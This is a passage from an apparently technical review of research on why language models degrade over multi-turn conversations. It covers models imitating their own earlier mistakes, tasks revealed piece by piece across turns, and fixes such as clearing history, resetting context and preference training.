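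Larger models can also drift more for a different reason. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tests whether models keep to a time period set earlier in a conversation. Their final answers were less accurate when they had to rely on their own earlier answers than when the researchers gave them correct context. Models with better factual knowledge often drifted more, and the paper's explanation is that their strong knowledge of the present is hard for a conversation to override. In that case the history had too little influence, so models that lose accuracy over several turns aren't always imitating their earlier replies.

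### Whether reasoning prevents it

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sinha and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models with this reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. The researchers suggest that training on correct results may have weakened the models' tendency to simply continue the text. The software also removed the reasoning from past turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh, which may have contributed.

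Asking ordinary models to reason step by step wasn't enough, and having models recheck the previous total before adding to it didn't solve the problem either. The Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks used up their context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the check itself.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, report a less encouraging result on harder problems. Across 11 models and 8 reasoning tasks, failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%, and the new attempts contained structurally similar errors. The effect persisted when the models received outside feedback, and even when they had successfully checked the attempts. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can redo a sum without looking at how it went wrong before, but a failed attempt at a hard problem contains an approach that the model may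 build on even after rejecting the answer.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting t steps in a row right is p^t. At 0.99 per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or 37%. If accuracy falls to 0.97 for the last 50 steps, the chance is 0.99^50 × 0.97^50, or 13%. A model has a 50% chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps at 0.99 and 23 at 0.97.

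The 13% figure applies when accuracy falls in every run, for example because of length. A model can't copy its own mistakes until it has made one, so this kind of self-imitation doesn't reduce the share of perfect runs. If average accuracy drops to 0.97 only because some runs already contain errors, and runs without errors stay at 0.99, that share is still 37%.

Self-imitation instead does harm by increasing the number of mistakes that follow the first. In the example, it doubles the expected number of errors in 100 steps from one to two. For most chats, the error count is the more useful measure, because users can tolerate a single mistake if the model recovers from it.

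### Repeated answers and fewer alternatives

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted answers in the conversation histories of ten models on ten tasks. In one condition, the user asked a question, the model appeared to give a wrong answer, and the exchange repeated, sometimes five or more times, before the real test. In another, the user suggested the wrong answer. Nobody pointed out the error in either condition.

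Averaged across the two conditions, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of their accuracy on geometry problems and 40% on coding problems. When the errors appeared as the model's own, the losses were 37% on geometry and 36% on coding.

For the coding test, the researchers gave each model 50 problems, out of 511, that it had failed at its first attempt. Because the models were tested on different problems, their scores can't be compared. The loss might also be smaller on problems that a model usually solves. However, in a separate check on 50 science questions, a model's initial accuracy on a question was only weakly related to its accuracy after seeing wrong answers, so the loss may not be much smaller on easy questions.

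Repeating the wrong answer lowered accuracy further. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy after one wrong answer and 24% to 62% after five, an extra loss of at least 14%. Much of this loss came from copying. On difficult science questions with four options, 45% of Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers matched the planted one after two repeats, and 94% did after five. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. The researchers had picked the planted option at random, so the model's existing tendency towards certain errors can't explain the matches.

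Even a correct example can narrow what a model writes. For each of five coding problems, Nam and colleagues showed the model a working but unusual solution and sampled 50 new programs. On one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs without the example and the same program all 50 times after seeing the example five times. Its output also narrowed to a single program on two other problems, but on another the number of different programs rose from 8 to 16. On open-ended questions from the PRISM collection, the number of different answers in 50 fell from 49 to about 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while for GPT-4.1 it fell only from 48 to 46. These counts treat any change of wording as a new answer, so they measure variety of text better than variety of ideas.

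On controversial claims, the three large models switched sides in 28% of their answers when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when it came from the user. A model's own earlier reply can thus influence it more than the user's opinion does.

The planted conversations are unusual, though, because few users ask the same question five times and accept the same wrong answer each time without comment. Such a history is close to ideal for eliciting copying, and a model might also infer that the user wants the same answer again. The experiment shows how strong the tendency to copy can be, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary chats produce it.

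### Attention to matching positions

An agent is a model that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result as new input. Its history fills with replies in much the same format. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined how models attend to such histories in eight environments, including a maze, a web shop and the number puzzle 2048.

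The researchers found diagonal attention, in which each token of a new reply puts unusually high weight on tokens near the same position in earlier replies. The tenth token, for example, puts unusually high weight on tokens around the tenth position. In a chart with the new reply along one side and an old one along the other, these weights form a diagonal line. The researchers measured the pattern by averaging all attention heads in the model's last layer and adding up each new token's attention to tokens within five places of the matching position. As the history grew, total attention to earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to the user's messages stayed about level, even though those messages were accumulating too.

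These patterns alone don't prove that diagonal attention causes imitation, and Wan and colleagues say they have not established the cause. Replies in a fixed format have similar content at matching positions, so a model that was only following the format might show the same diagonal line. A direct test would suppress the diagonal attention and leave the text unchanged, much as Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads.

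Their maze experiment is better evidence for imitation itself. They put the model at the same point in the maze and gave it one of two invented histories, either a direct route (left, left, up, up) or a pointless one (right, left, right, left). After the pointless moves, a model that could see only its last six rounds scored 3.1. The four planted moves soon dropped out of view, but by then the model had filled those six rounds with more poor moves of its own. When the researchers periodically cleared most of the history, the score was 32.8.

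The table gives average scores over the eight tasks for different ways of handling the history. With periodic clearing, the history grows to 12 rounds and is then cut back to the latest round. The summary method makes the same cut but adds a summary of what it removes.

| What the model received | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
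| Periodic clearing with a summary | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |

Periodic clearing did best on average for all three models, and adding a summary did not improve it on these tasks. The researchers report results for the best settings they found for each method, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. The settings matter a good deal. The Qwen model scored 62.2 when its history never grew past two rounds, and 60.7 when each cut removed only one round. The model needs some history to act on, but it seems to benefit from having nearly all of it cleared occasionally.

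Clearing the history also lowers performance in tasks where early information matters later. GPT-4o mini scored higher with its full history in a simulated household (62.0 against 54.5) and in the web shop (45.5 against 39.8).

### How many failures come from earlier replies

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user gives the conditions of a problem one message at a time, or starts with wrong conditions and corrects them. In their opening example, the model advises a user in a hurry to book a car, and the user then lowers the budget. The model sticks with the car and suggests finding someone to share it, which takes time the user doesn't have.

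Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each final reply with the one before and rate the similarity of their reasoning as weak, moderate or strong. GPT-4o rated most pairs strong. The distribution of ratings was almost the same whether the conversation ended with a right or wrong answer. The researchers conclude that models retain earlier reasoning regardless of its quality.

A strong rating isn't a fault in itself, because a correct solution should look much like the last one if the user changes one number. The comparison between the two groups is more informative, but the researchers sorted conversations by the final answer rather than the quality of the earlier replies, so some of the "bad" histories may have been sound until the last step.

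GPT-4o also sorted the failures by cause. In 70% to 90% of them, either an error in an earlier reply carried over, or earlier replies that looked correct misled the model once new information arrived. In the rest, the model made an unrelated mistake in the last turn. Early replies in conversations like these are often wrong because the model answers before it has all the conditions.

That share is probably too high for failures in general. Chen and colleagues used only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when all the information came in one message. This helps isolate the effect of the conversation, but it excludes many problems the model would have failed anyway. The labels are also one model's interpretation of a transcript, which is weaker evidence than a test that removes the earlier replies. When Huang and colleagues ran such a test, accuracy recovered only partly,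 although removing a reply also removes any useful work in it.

Sinha and colleagues made a rougher estimate for agents by reading through annotated failures from three existing benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in a web shop and 48% in a simulated household resembled the effect in their arithmetic task. They warn that it is hard to identify wrong steps in such tasks objectively. These estimates range from 20% to 90% in large part because the tasks differed and the readers were looking for different things.

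### Training models to resist

Wan and colleagues trained models to prefer the actions they choose with less history. At a given point in a task, the model generates one action with a short history (six rounds) and another with as long a history as possible. If the two differ, they form a training pair, with the short-history action preferred. The method needs no score from the environment because it assumes that the short-history action is usually better, which is reasonable given the results in the table.

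The training uses direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from pairs. It minimizes

L = −E[ log σ( β·log(π_θ(a_short | c) / π_ref(a_short | c)) − β·log(π_θ(a_long | c) / π_ref(a_long | c)) ) ].

Here c is the short history, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. Each ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of an action. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given change counts. The loss falls as training makes a_short more likely relative to a_long. Both actions are scored with the short history as input, so the model learns which action to prefer without training on long histories.

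Training raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history, which is well below the 68.9 that clearing achieved without training. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, going from 59.2 to 59.8 with clearing and from 48.3 to 47.9 with the full history. The standard errors for Qwen were around half a point, so Llama's 0.6-point gain could easily be chance. The training pairs also came from the same eight tasks as the test. The method is therefore promising for Qwen3-8B but unproven as a general remedy.

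Chen and colleagues instead used the model's answer to a complete request as a guide. They selected conversations in which the model did worse than when it received all the information in one message. For each, the model wrote a group of G final replies, and training reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. The reward for a reply m is

R = R_v + R_s / G,

where R_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and

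R_s = ( Π_t π_ref(m_t | full request, m_{<t}) )^(1/|m|).

R_s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model gives to the reply's tokens when it sees the whole request at once. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is 0.71. A reply that still relies on outdated reasoning should have a low R_s, because the original model would be unlikely to produce that reasoning from the full request. Dividing R_s by G keeps its contribution small, so a high R_s can't raise a wrong answer's score above a correct one's.

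On maths problems with the conditions spread over several turns, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 49.3% to 71.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, reached 63.6%. Averaged over the tasks, this ordinary training accounted for between 60% and 88% of the improvement in each of the four models, so much of the benefit came simply from practising on conversations. The comparison with complete requests usually improved results further, including on coding problems, which weren't part of the training. After training, the final replies still closely resembled the previous ones in conversations where the original model had succeeded, but less so where it had failed, as the researchers intended. They acknowledge that the method can't help with problems that the model fails even when it has all the information.

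Nam and colleagues planted errors in the conversation history during training and rewarded models for answering correctly. When the errors appeared as the model's own, accuracy was on average 43% higher than after the same training without planted errors. With three wrong replies in the history, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 4% to 34%. The 4% is far below the 25% expected from guessing because the model kept copying the wrong option. The larger Qwen3-4B, however, did not improve on average on the logical reasoning tests.

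The training also did little to help models correct themselves over several attempts in a live conversation. Nam and colleagues explain that a model can learn to ignore a wrong answer in its history and return to its normal accuracy, but that accuracy is low on problems it couldn't solve in the first place.

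## Requests revealed over several turns

People often start a chat with an incomplete request and add the details later. A user planning a trip might ask for a hotel, mention the budget in the next message and the dates in the one after. Researchers imitate this with a sharded request, a complete task cut into pieces that the user reveals one turn at a time. By the last turn, the model has received everything in the original task. If it still does worse than when it gets the whole task in one message, the cause must be the way the information arrived or the model's own earlier replies.

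### Cutting up a task

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) made sharded versions of about 600 tasks from existing tests. Models had to write Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solve elementary maths problems, write captions for tables, and summarise sets of about twenty documents.

In one of the maths problems, the task is to work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The sharded version has five pieces. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four separately add that the fight is with his sister, how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. In every sharded problem, the first piece gives the overall aim, and the others have to make sense in any order.

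GPT-4o split each task into pieces and reworded them so that each could stand alone. To check that no information had been lost, the researchers joined the pieces back into one message, once in order and once shuffled. They dropped any task on which either version scored below 80% of the original's score, and reviewed the rest by hand.

A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had access to all the pieces of the request and the conversation so far, chose the piece that fitted best and rephrased it. The model under test was not told that more information was coming. On tasks with a definite right answer, the conversation ended as a success as soon as the model gave that answer, and as a failure if the pieces ran out first. A wrong guess in the first turn therefore did not by itself count as a failure. The researchers inspected 200 conversations and judged about 98% of them valid.

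### The size of the loss

Fifteen models attempted the tasks ten times in each format, in more than 200,000 conversations overall. Performance was on average 39% lower when the pieces arrived one at a time. This is a relative loss, so a fall from 80 to 49 is a 39% loss. Every model did worse on every kind of task, and the average loss per model ranged from 34% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 97.4 to 68.1 on Python functions and from 97.3 to 43.8 on database queries. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

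As a control, the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message. They kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The figure is high partly because the researchers had already dropped the tasks that suffered most from rewording. Dropping them doesn't weaken the comparison between the list and the conversation, since both used the same pieces.

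GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini attempted 31 tasks split into two to eight pieces. Both models were much less reliable when they received a task in two pieces than when they received it all at once, and splitting the tasks further made little difference.

Spreading a request over several turns also does little harm on some tasks. When the user supplied a ten-sentence German text two sentences at a time, the same two models translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. A model can translate each pair of sentences separately, whereas in the snowball problem, the rate at which Jay's snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

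### Aptitude and unreliability

Repeating each task let Laban and Hayashi measure how much the results varied. If S₁, …, S_N are a model's scores on one task, each between 0 and 100, they define

average performance: P̄ = (1/N) · Σ S_i

aptitude: A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability: U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

In the sharded conversations, aptitude was on average 16% lower than with a single message, while unreliability was 112% higher. The gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task averaged about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mainly became less reliable and lost only a little ability.

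The definitions make that conclusion more likely. On four of the six kinds of task, each run scores either 0 or 100. Suppose a model that succeeded in all ten runs now succeeds in only three. Its 90th percentile is still 100, while its 10th falls from 100 to 0. The model now fails most of the time, yet by these measures it has lost no aptitude and has become as unreliable as possible. High aptitude here means only that the model still succeeds sometimes. This is useful to know because it suggests that a second attempt may work after the first fails.

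Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, did little to make sharded conversations more reliable. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token. When the whole task was in one message, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, making the same change for both GPT-4o and the simulated user cut it only from 41.0 to 29.7. Rounding differences in the hardware leave some randomness even at zero, and its effects carry over from turn to turn.

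### How a guess becomes a premise

The snowball problem can illustrate the failure Laban and Hayashi describe. Suppose the model takes the second piece to mean that Jay and his sister are making the snowballs together, and says so. When the user adds that Jay makes 20 an hour, the model doubles this to 40. When the user gives the target of 60, the model answers an hour and a half. Finally, the user says that 2 melt every 15 minutes, which is 8 an hour. The model works out 60 / (40 − 8) and answers just under two hours. The correct answer is 60 / (20 − 8), or five hours.

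The model's last reply uses every number the user gave, and its arithmetic is correct. The error comes from a guess the model made in the second turn. The simulated user neither confirmed nor corrected the guess, since its job was only to supply the next piece of the request.

One of the recorded conversations went wrong in a similar way. Llama 3.1 8B was asked to calculate a total number of calories, and the correct answer was 85,000. After the first message, it described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It interpreted the later details correctly but also kept revising the pastries it had invented, and its final answer gave the calories for only one kind of muffin.

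The timing of the first answer fits this account. In the maths and Python tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't make the models wait. Harder problems may, for example, have opening messages that sound complete and lead the model to answer early. The comparison wasn't possible in the other four kinds of task, because the models usually answered straight away.

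Correct Python programs from sharded conversations were also 27% longer than those written from a single message, a sign that they contained leftover material. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents each turn, 20% of the citations at the eighth turn were to the newest documents, compared with 8% each for those from the second and third turns. A model could make errors by neglecting the middle of the conversation even if it had made no early guess.

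### Results for newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the six tests with newer models. The loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

The improvement may be smaller than those two figures suggest, because they seem to use different baselines. The Decoder describes the new loss as measured against the joined pieces, whereas the earlier 39% was measured against the original wording. Against the joined pieces, the earlier loss would have been roughly 36%.

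Other tests of recent models give mixed results. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran four of the six tasks with the pieces in a fixed, logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from 83.2% to 39.4% on Python, while DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning fell from 98.3% to 78.4%. A confusing order of information therefore can't be the main cause of these drops, and newer models don't necessarily lose less.

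It is uncertain how well these figures describe real chats. Incomplete requests are common. Laban and Hayashi cite an experiment in which people were given complete questions to ask a chatbot in their own way, and revealed all the details only 34% of the time. They also think their results understate the problem, because the simulated user always supplies everything the model needs. Laban made a similar point to The Decoder's readers about users who change their minds. But the simulation could also exaggerate the loss, because a real user who read that Jay and his sister were working together would probably object.

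### Early guesses or misread intentions

Liu and colleagues dispute the idea that the models have become unreliable. They argue that an early guess is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpful answers over repeated questions. The real trouble, in their view, is that the model misunderstands what the user wants. They split the model's behaviour into two factors:

p(reply | history) = Σ_I p(reply | I) · p(I | history),

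where I stands for the user's intention. The first factor is the ability to carry out a known task, which they take to be stable. The second is the ability to work out what the task is, and they locate the loss there.

They go on to argue that no model could recover the intention from the conversation alone, because users leave too much out. A larger model would merely get better at guessing what an average user means. As evidence, they note that models of very different sizes suffer a similar relative loss of about 60%. (In Laban and Hayashi's results, 60% is roughly the share of performance that the models kept.)

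This argument doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. By the last turn the user has revealed every piece, and models that receive the same pieces in one message do almost as well as they do on the original task, so the user's words must be enough to identify the intention. Relying too heavily on their own replies could also explain why the models all show a similar loss.

A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. When the user gives the melting rate and says nothing about Jay's sister, the model may take the silence as agreement. Liu and colleagues also make this point, and suggest, as an example, the rule that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. The two explanations then overlap, because a model can only mistake silence for agreement if it has already made an assumption.

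Liu and colleagues tested their idea by adding a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The answering model receives only the rewritten request. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derived from tasks that had failed in conversation but succeeded in a single message. The researchers used five tasks of each kind to derive the rules and left them out of the test.

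With the mediator, GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with 92.7% for complete requests (though the four task scores in the paper average 91.1%). GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 53.6% to 73.9% with the mediator, but only to 54.7% with a plain summary of the conversation and 56.5% with a system that stores and retrieves facts from it. Because the summary and the retrieval system helped so little, forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

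However, the test can't show that misread intentions cause the loss, because the mediator both clarifies the request and keeps the old replies away from the model that answers. One of its sample rules is to take information only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a version that passed on the user's messages without interpreting them.

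Laban and Hayashi's list of joined pieces comes close to that. On the same four kinds of task, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 with the list, about ten points more than with the mediator. The scores come from different experiments, but they suggest that the model can recover most of its performance without a mediator reconstructing the user's intention. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users all behaved in much the same way, so their results don't test adaptation to individual people.

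### Removing the model's own replies

A more direct test keeps the user's messages and deletes only the model's replies. Huang and colleagues did this with the 103 sharded maths problems and four models, including GPT-5.2. Accuracy was in line with Laban and Hayashi's results when the replies were kept, and partly recovered when they were deleted. In the conversations that improved, the researchers found that the original replies had contained invented details that spread over several turns and, in one case, a flawed argument that led the model to call the problem impossible.

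The recovery may have been incomplete because of how they removed the replies. In their standard setup, they replace each reply with a placeholder and instruct the model to "focus only on answering the user's most recent message". If they used the same instruction for the maths problems, it was unsuitable, since most of the information was in earlier messages.

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) ran a cleaner comparison on 48 of these problems, after excluding 17 that he had used before or that seemed to change meaning when split. Three models answered every turn both with the full history and with only the user's messages. He fixed the analysis before collecting the data. The table gives the share of problems that each model solved in the last turn, with p-values adjusted for testing three models.

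| Model | Replies kept | Replies removed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 | 0.026 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 | 0.125 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 | 0.354 | 0.004 |

The difference for GPT-4o-mini was 0.208, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.063 to 0.354. Llama-4 Scout's difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Across all three models, only the version without replies succeeded in 34 cases, and only the version with replies succeeded in 5.

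Without its replies, GPT-4o-mini scored about the same as the 88 it got on whole maths problems in Laban and Hayashi's experiment. The comparison is rough, because the prompts and the selection of problems differed, but it suggests that the replies caused most of the loss on this task.

Mistral-7B failed differently. Şenol had asked the models to end each reply with either a final answer or a statement that they needed more information. When Mistral-7B could see its earlier replies, it tended to keep asking for information in the last turn, even though it already had everything it needed. It answered when those replies were removed. A premature guess can't explain this. The model seems to have imitated the form of its own earlier replies, with no false premise involved.

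These models are small or old. The GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024, and Mistral-7B from 2023. Llama-4 Scout, the most accurate of the three, also showed the smallest difference, although it had little room to improve. Şenol adds that deleting the replies shortens the input and moves the user's messages closer together, so the content of the replies may not explain the whole effect.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), co-written by Laban, includes a test of a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 107 database tasks. The model scored 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% with only the user's messages, and 63.6% with those messages joined into one. Without the assistant's replies, spreading the request over several messages did not visibly lower the score.

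The same researchers tried to find which parts of the model's replies lowered its accuracy. They took 111 passages from replies in 30 conversations and reran the last turn many times with and without each passage. The average passage made almost no difference. Sixteen raised or lowered accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, compared with about nine expected by chance. This fits the hypothesis that a few statements, such as the one about Jay's sister, cause most of the loss in accuracy.

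### Recaps and fresh starts

If old replies mislead the model, restating the request might help. Laban and Hayashi tested two ways of doing this. In the first, the user sent a final message repeating all their earlier ones. In the second, each of the user's messages repeated the earlier ones before adding the next piece of the request. The table shows average scores across four kinds of task.

| How the user gave the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
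|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats all earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss, but it is the less realistic method because there is usually no way for the user or the software to tell which turn will be the last. Repeating the request in every message is easier in practice but helped less, especially with GPT-4o.

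The recap also bears on the dispute over causes. The last message in that condition contained the whole request, much like the joined pieces, and yet GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower and GPT-4o 14 points lower. Ambiguity in the user's final message can explain little of that gap. The main difference was that the old conversation was still there. (The recap used the simulated user's own wording, which occasionally lost a detail, but the inspection found this in only a few percent of messages.)

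Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to start a new conversation when one goes badly, and to put all their requirements in the first message. To avoid retyping them, they suggest, users can ask the model to consolidate everything they have said and paste the result into the new chat. Users should read the result before pasting it, because the model's old replies are still in its context when it writes the summary, and one of its own guesses about Jay's sister could easily end up among the user's requirements.

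The database experiment with GPT-5.4 mini supports this caution. The researchers had a model condense the conversation at every turn and told it to preserve the content, so a faithful summary also preserved the mistakes. Accuracy was 53.3% in one run and 47.7% in another, compared with 56.1% for the full history.

### Resetting automatically

A program could restart the conversation without the user having to notice that anything was wrong. ERGO, a method that Khalid and colleagues published in 2025, does so when the model becomes uncertain. It measures the uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions for the next token,

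H = −Σ p_i · ln p_i,

where p_i is the probability of each possible token. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.06. When the entropy jumps, ERGO rewrites the user's messages as a single prompt and drops the replies.

A trigger of this kind can only work if the model becomes uncertain when it goes wrong. In the snowball example, the model might be quite confident once it had accepted its own guess. Şenol tested three other warning signs: whether repeated answers agreed, whether the reasoning contradicted itself, and whether repeated explanations were worded alike. None predicted which conversations would fail. He could measure agreement on only 29 of the 48 problems, so it might still be weakly linked to failure. He didn't test token entropy.

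*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes a more elaborate method, AC3. Before each reply, a separate model works out the current request from the user's messages alone. It then compares the earlier replies with that request and lists what they got right and wrong. Finally, AC3 edits the history by adding the analysis to the conversation, having a model rewrite the conversation, or replacing it with the reconstructed request and a record of any correct work. The default is replacement, which the researchers call a reset. AC3 allows at most three resets per conversation and none in the first turn or two.

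The table compares these methods on sharded tasks with GPT-5-mini. The percentages imply only about 20 to 25 tasks of each kind.

| What the model received | Maths | Python | Database | Software commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| ERGO | 80.0 | 43.9 | 12.0 | 43.5–52.2 |
| AC3 with limited resets | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| User's messages only | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |

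The researchers chose tasks that the model had often failed with the full history. A plain second attempt at such tasks would tend to do better, so the improvements over the first row are probably inflated. The ERGO scores also come from researchers promoting a rival method. Both methods seem to help, but on three of the four kinds of task neither did as well as deleting the replies.

AC3's results are more convincing on tasks that the researchers hadn't selected for difficulty. Without the limit on resets, AC3 raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 56.1% to 75.7% on the 107 database tasks and from 83.0% to 92.0% on 100 Python tasks. On maths, it is hard to tell whether the reset helped. In a larger set of runs, 47% of the analyses already contained the answer, and the method didn't help in the rest.

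The model that reconstructs the request must not see the old replies. When it did, a version of AC3 that adds its analysis to the conversation fell from 80% to 40% on maths and from 53% to 11% on Python, both below the scores with no analysis. Telling the model to rely only on the user's messages didn't solve the problem. The drops are large, though they come from single runs on few tasks. They are another reason for users to copy their own messages into a new chat instead of asking the model to collect them.

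AC3 needs extra model calls before a reply. On the database tasks, limiting the resets cut the number of calls to 41% and kept most of the benefit, with an improvement of 17.8 percentage points compared with 19.6 without the limit. The method also discards far more than the errors. An unlimited reset kept only five of the 66 passages that the researchers could trace. When they planted one true and one false statement in the replies, resets removed the false one almost every time but did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

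This does little harm when the user's messages contain the whole task, as they do in a sharded request. But in the Lisbon chat, a reset could delete the hotels that "Which is better?" refers to. The problem is worse for agents that use tools, because these methods delete the results of their actions.

The researchers tested this with 19 simulated calls to a phone company's technical support, each run three times with three models. With the full history, the models scored between 68% and 79%. With their replies and tool results removed, all three scored zero because they kept repeating the same checks until they ran out of steps. With AC3 and limited resets, they scored between 58% and 72%. Each model scored 7 to 12 points lower than with the full history, but with so few calls those differences could be due to chance.

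## Details carried into a later turn where they do not belong

In a real conversation that Huang and colleagues reran with GPT-5.2, the user asked for Python code to draw a UMAP plot and later wrote, "Use TSNE instead." UMAP and t-SNE both draw complex data as points on a flat chart, with similar items close together. The model's UMAP code measured similarity with the Jaccard metric, which suits data with yes-or-no labels, and its new t-SNE code used the same metric. When the model answered without its earlier replies in the history, its t-SNE code left the metric at its default.

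Huang and colleagues say the carried-over metric is a bug because it doesn't work with the t-SNE routine in scikit-learn, a Python library. An LLM judge gave the code 3 out of 10, compared with 8 for the version written without the old replies.

The bug is doubtful, however. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *TSNE* accepts any metric listed for SciPy's *pdist*, which includes Jaccard. In Debian's copy of the source code, *_t_sne.py*, the default method finds neighbouring points using whatever metric the user has chosen. In a comment there, a programmer says they are unsure what a different metric implies for the method, so Jaccard may be a poor choice, but the code should run. The supposedly clean version may fail instead, because it sets n_iter, a parameter that scikit-learn renamed max_iter in version 1.5.

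There was also some reason to keep the metric, because the choice of metric depends on the data rather than the plotting method, and the user seems to have been plotting the same data. A detail from an earlier turn isn't necessarily misapplied, and it can take expert knowledge to tell whether it still fits.

### Five types of context pollution

Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote with the full history in 150 WildChat conversations. Claude looked for replies harmed by GPT-5.2's own earlier replies and sorted them into five types. The counts in the table are for GPT-5.2, but the examples come from several models.

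| Type | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override (the model follows an earlier reply instead of the new instruction) | 39 | The user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on its Python tutorial, and it wrote another tutorial. |
| Incorrect code carryover | 30 | GPT-5.2 accepted a user's correction to its chart code but kept the import paths it had invented. |
| Factual hallucination carryover | 27 | A Qwen3 model listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, then repeated both in its next reply. |
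| Reasoning trace carryover | 6 | Qwen3-4B's reasoning about a recipe program contained about 30 items beginning with "Also", and more than 50 two turns later. |
| Formula carryover | 1 | A DeepSeek model reused a formula from its previous reply and misread one of the symbols. |

In the formula case, the model wrote that the probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(θ·s) and called θ the temperature. Temperature normally divides the score, as in exp(s/T), so θ is 1/T. In its next reply, the model took a low θ to mean a low temperature and wrongly concluded that low temperatures spread the probability more evenly. With three tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0.5, setting θ to 0.5 gives the top token a probability of 48%, while setting T to 0.5 gives it 84%.

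The judge flagged 104 of the 729 replies (14.3%), in 59 of the 150 conversations (39.3%). The counts in the table add up to 103, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the flagged replies had been scattered at random, about half the conversations would have contained at least one. They were concentrated in fewer conversations, either because errors persist from one reply to the next or because some conversations are more prone to them.

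The 14.3% is a rough estimate. The judge's average confidence in the three most common types was about 0.75. The researchers checked only some of the flagged replies by hand and did not report how many were wrong. The t-SNE example had been through human review too. The judge was also given only one version of each reply, so it had to infer from the resemblance between replies that an earlier one had caused the problem.

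### Replacing the old replies with filler

Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of the model's earlier replies caused the errors, not the length of the history. For the 96 flagged replies of the three most common types, they replaced all the model's earlier replies with filler of the same length, using random Wikipedia passages or, for the coding errors, random pieces of Python code. They left the user's messages unchanged and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no context pollution in any of the 96 new replies.

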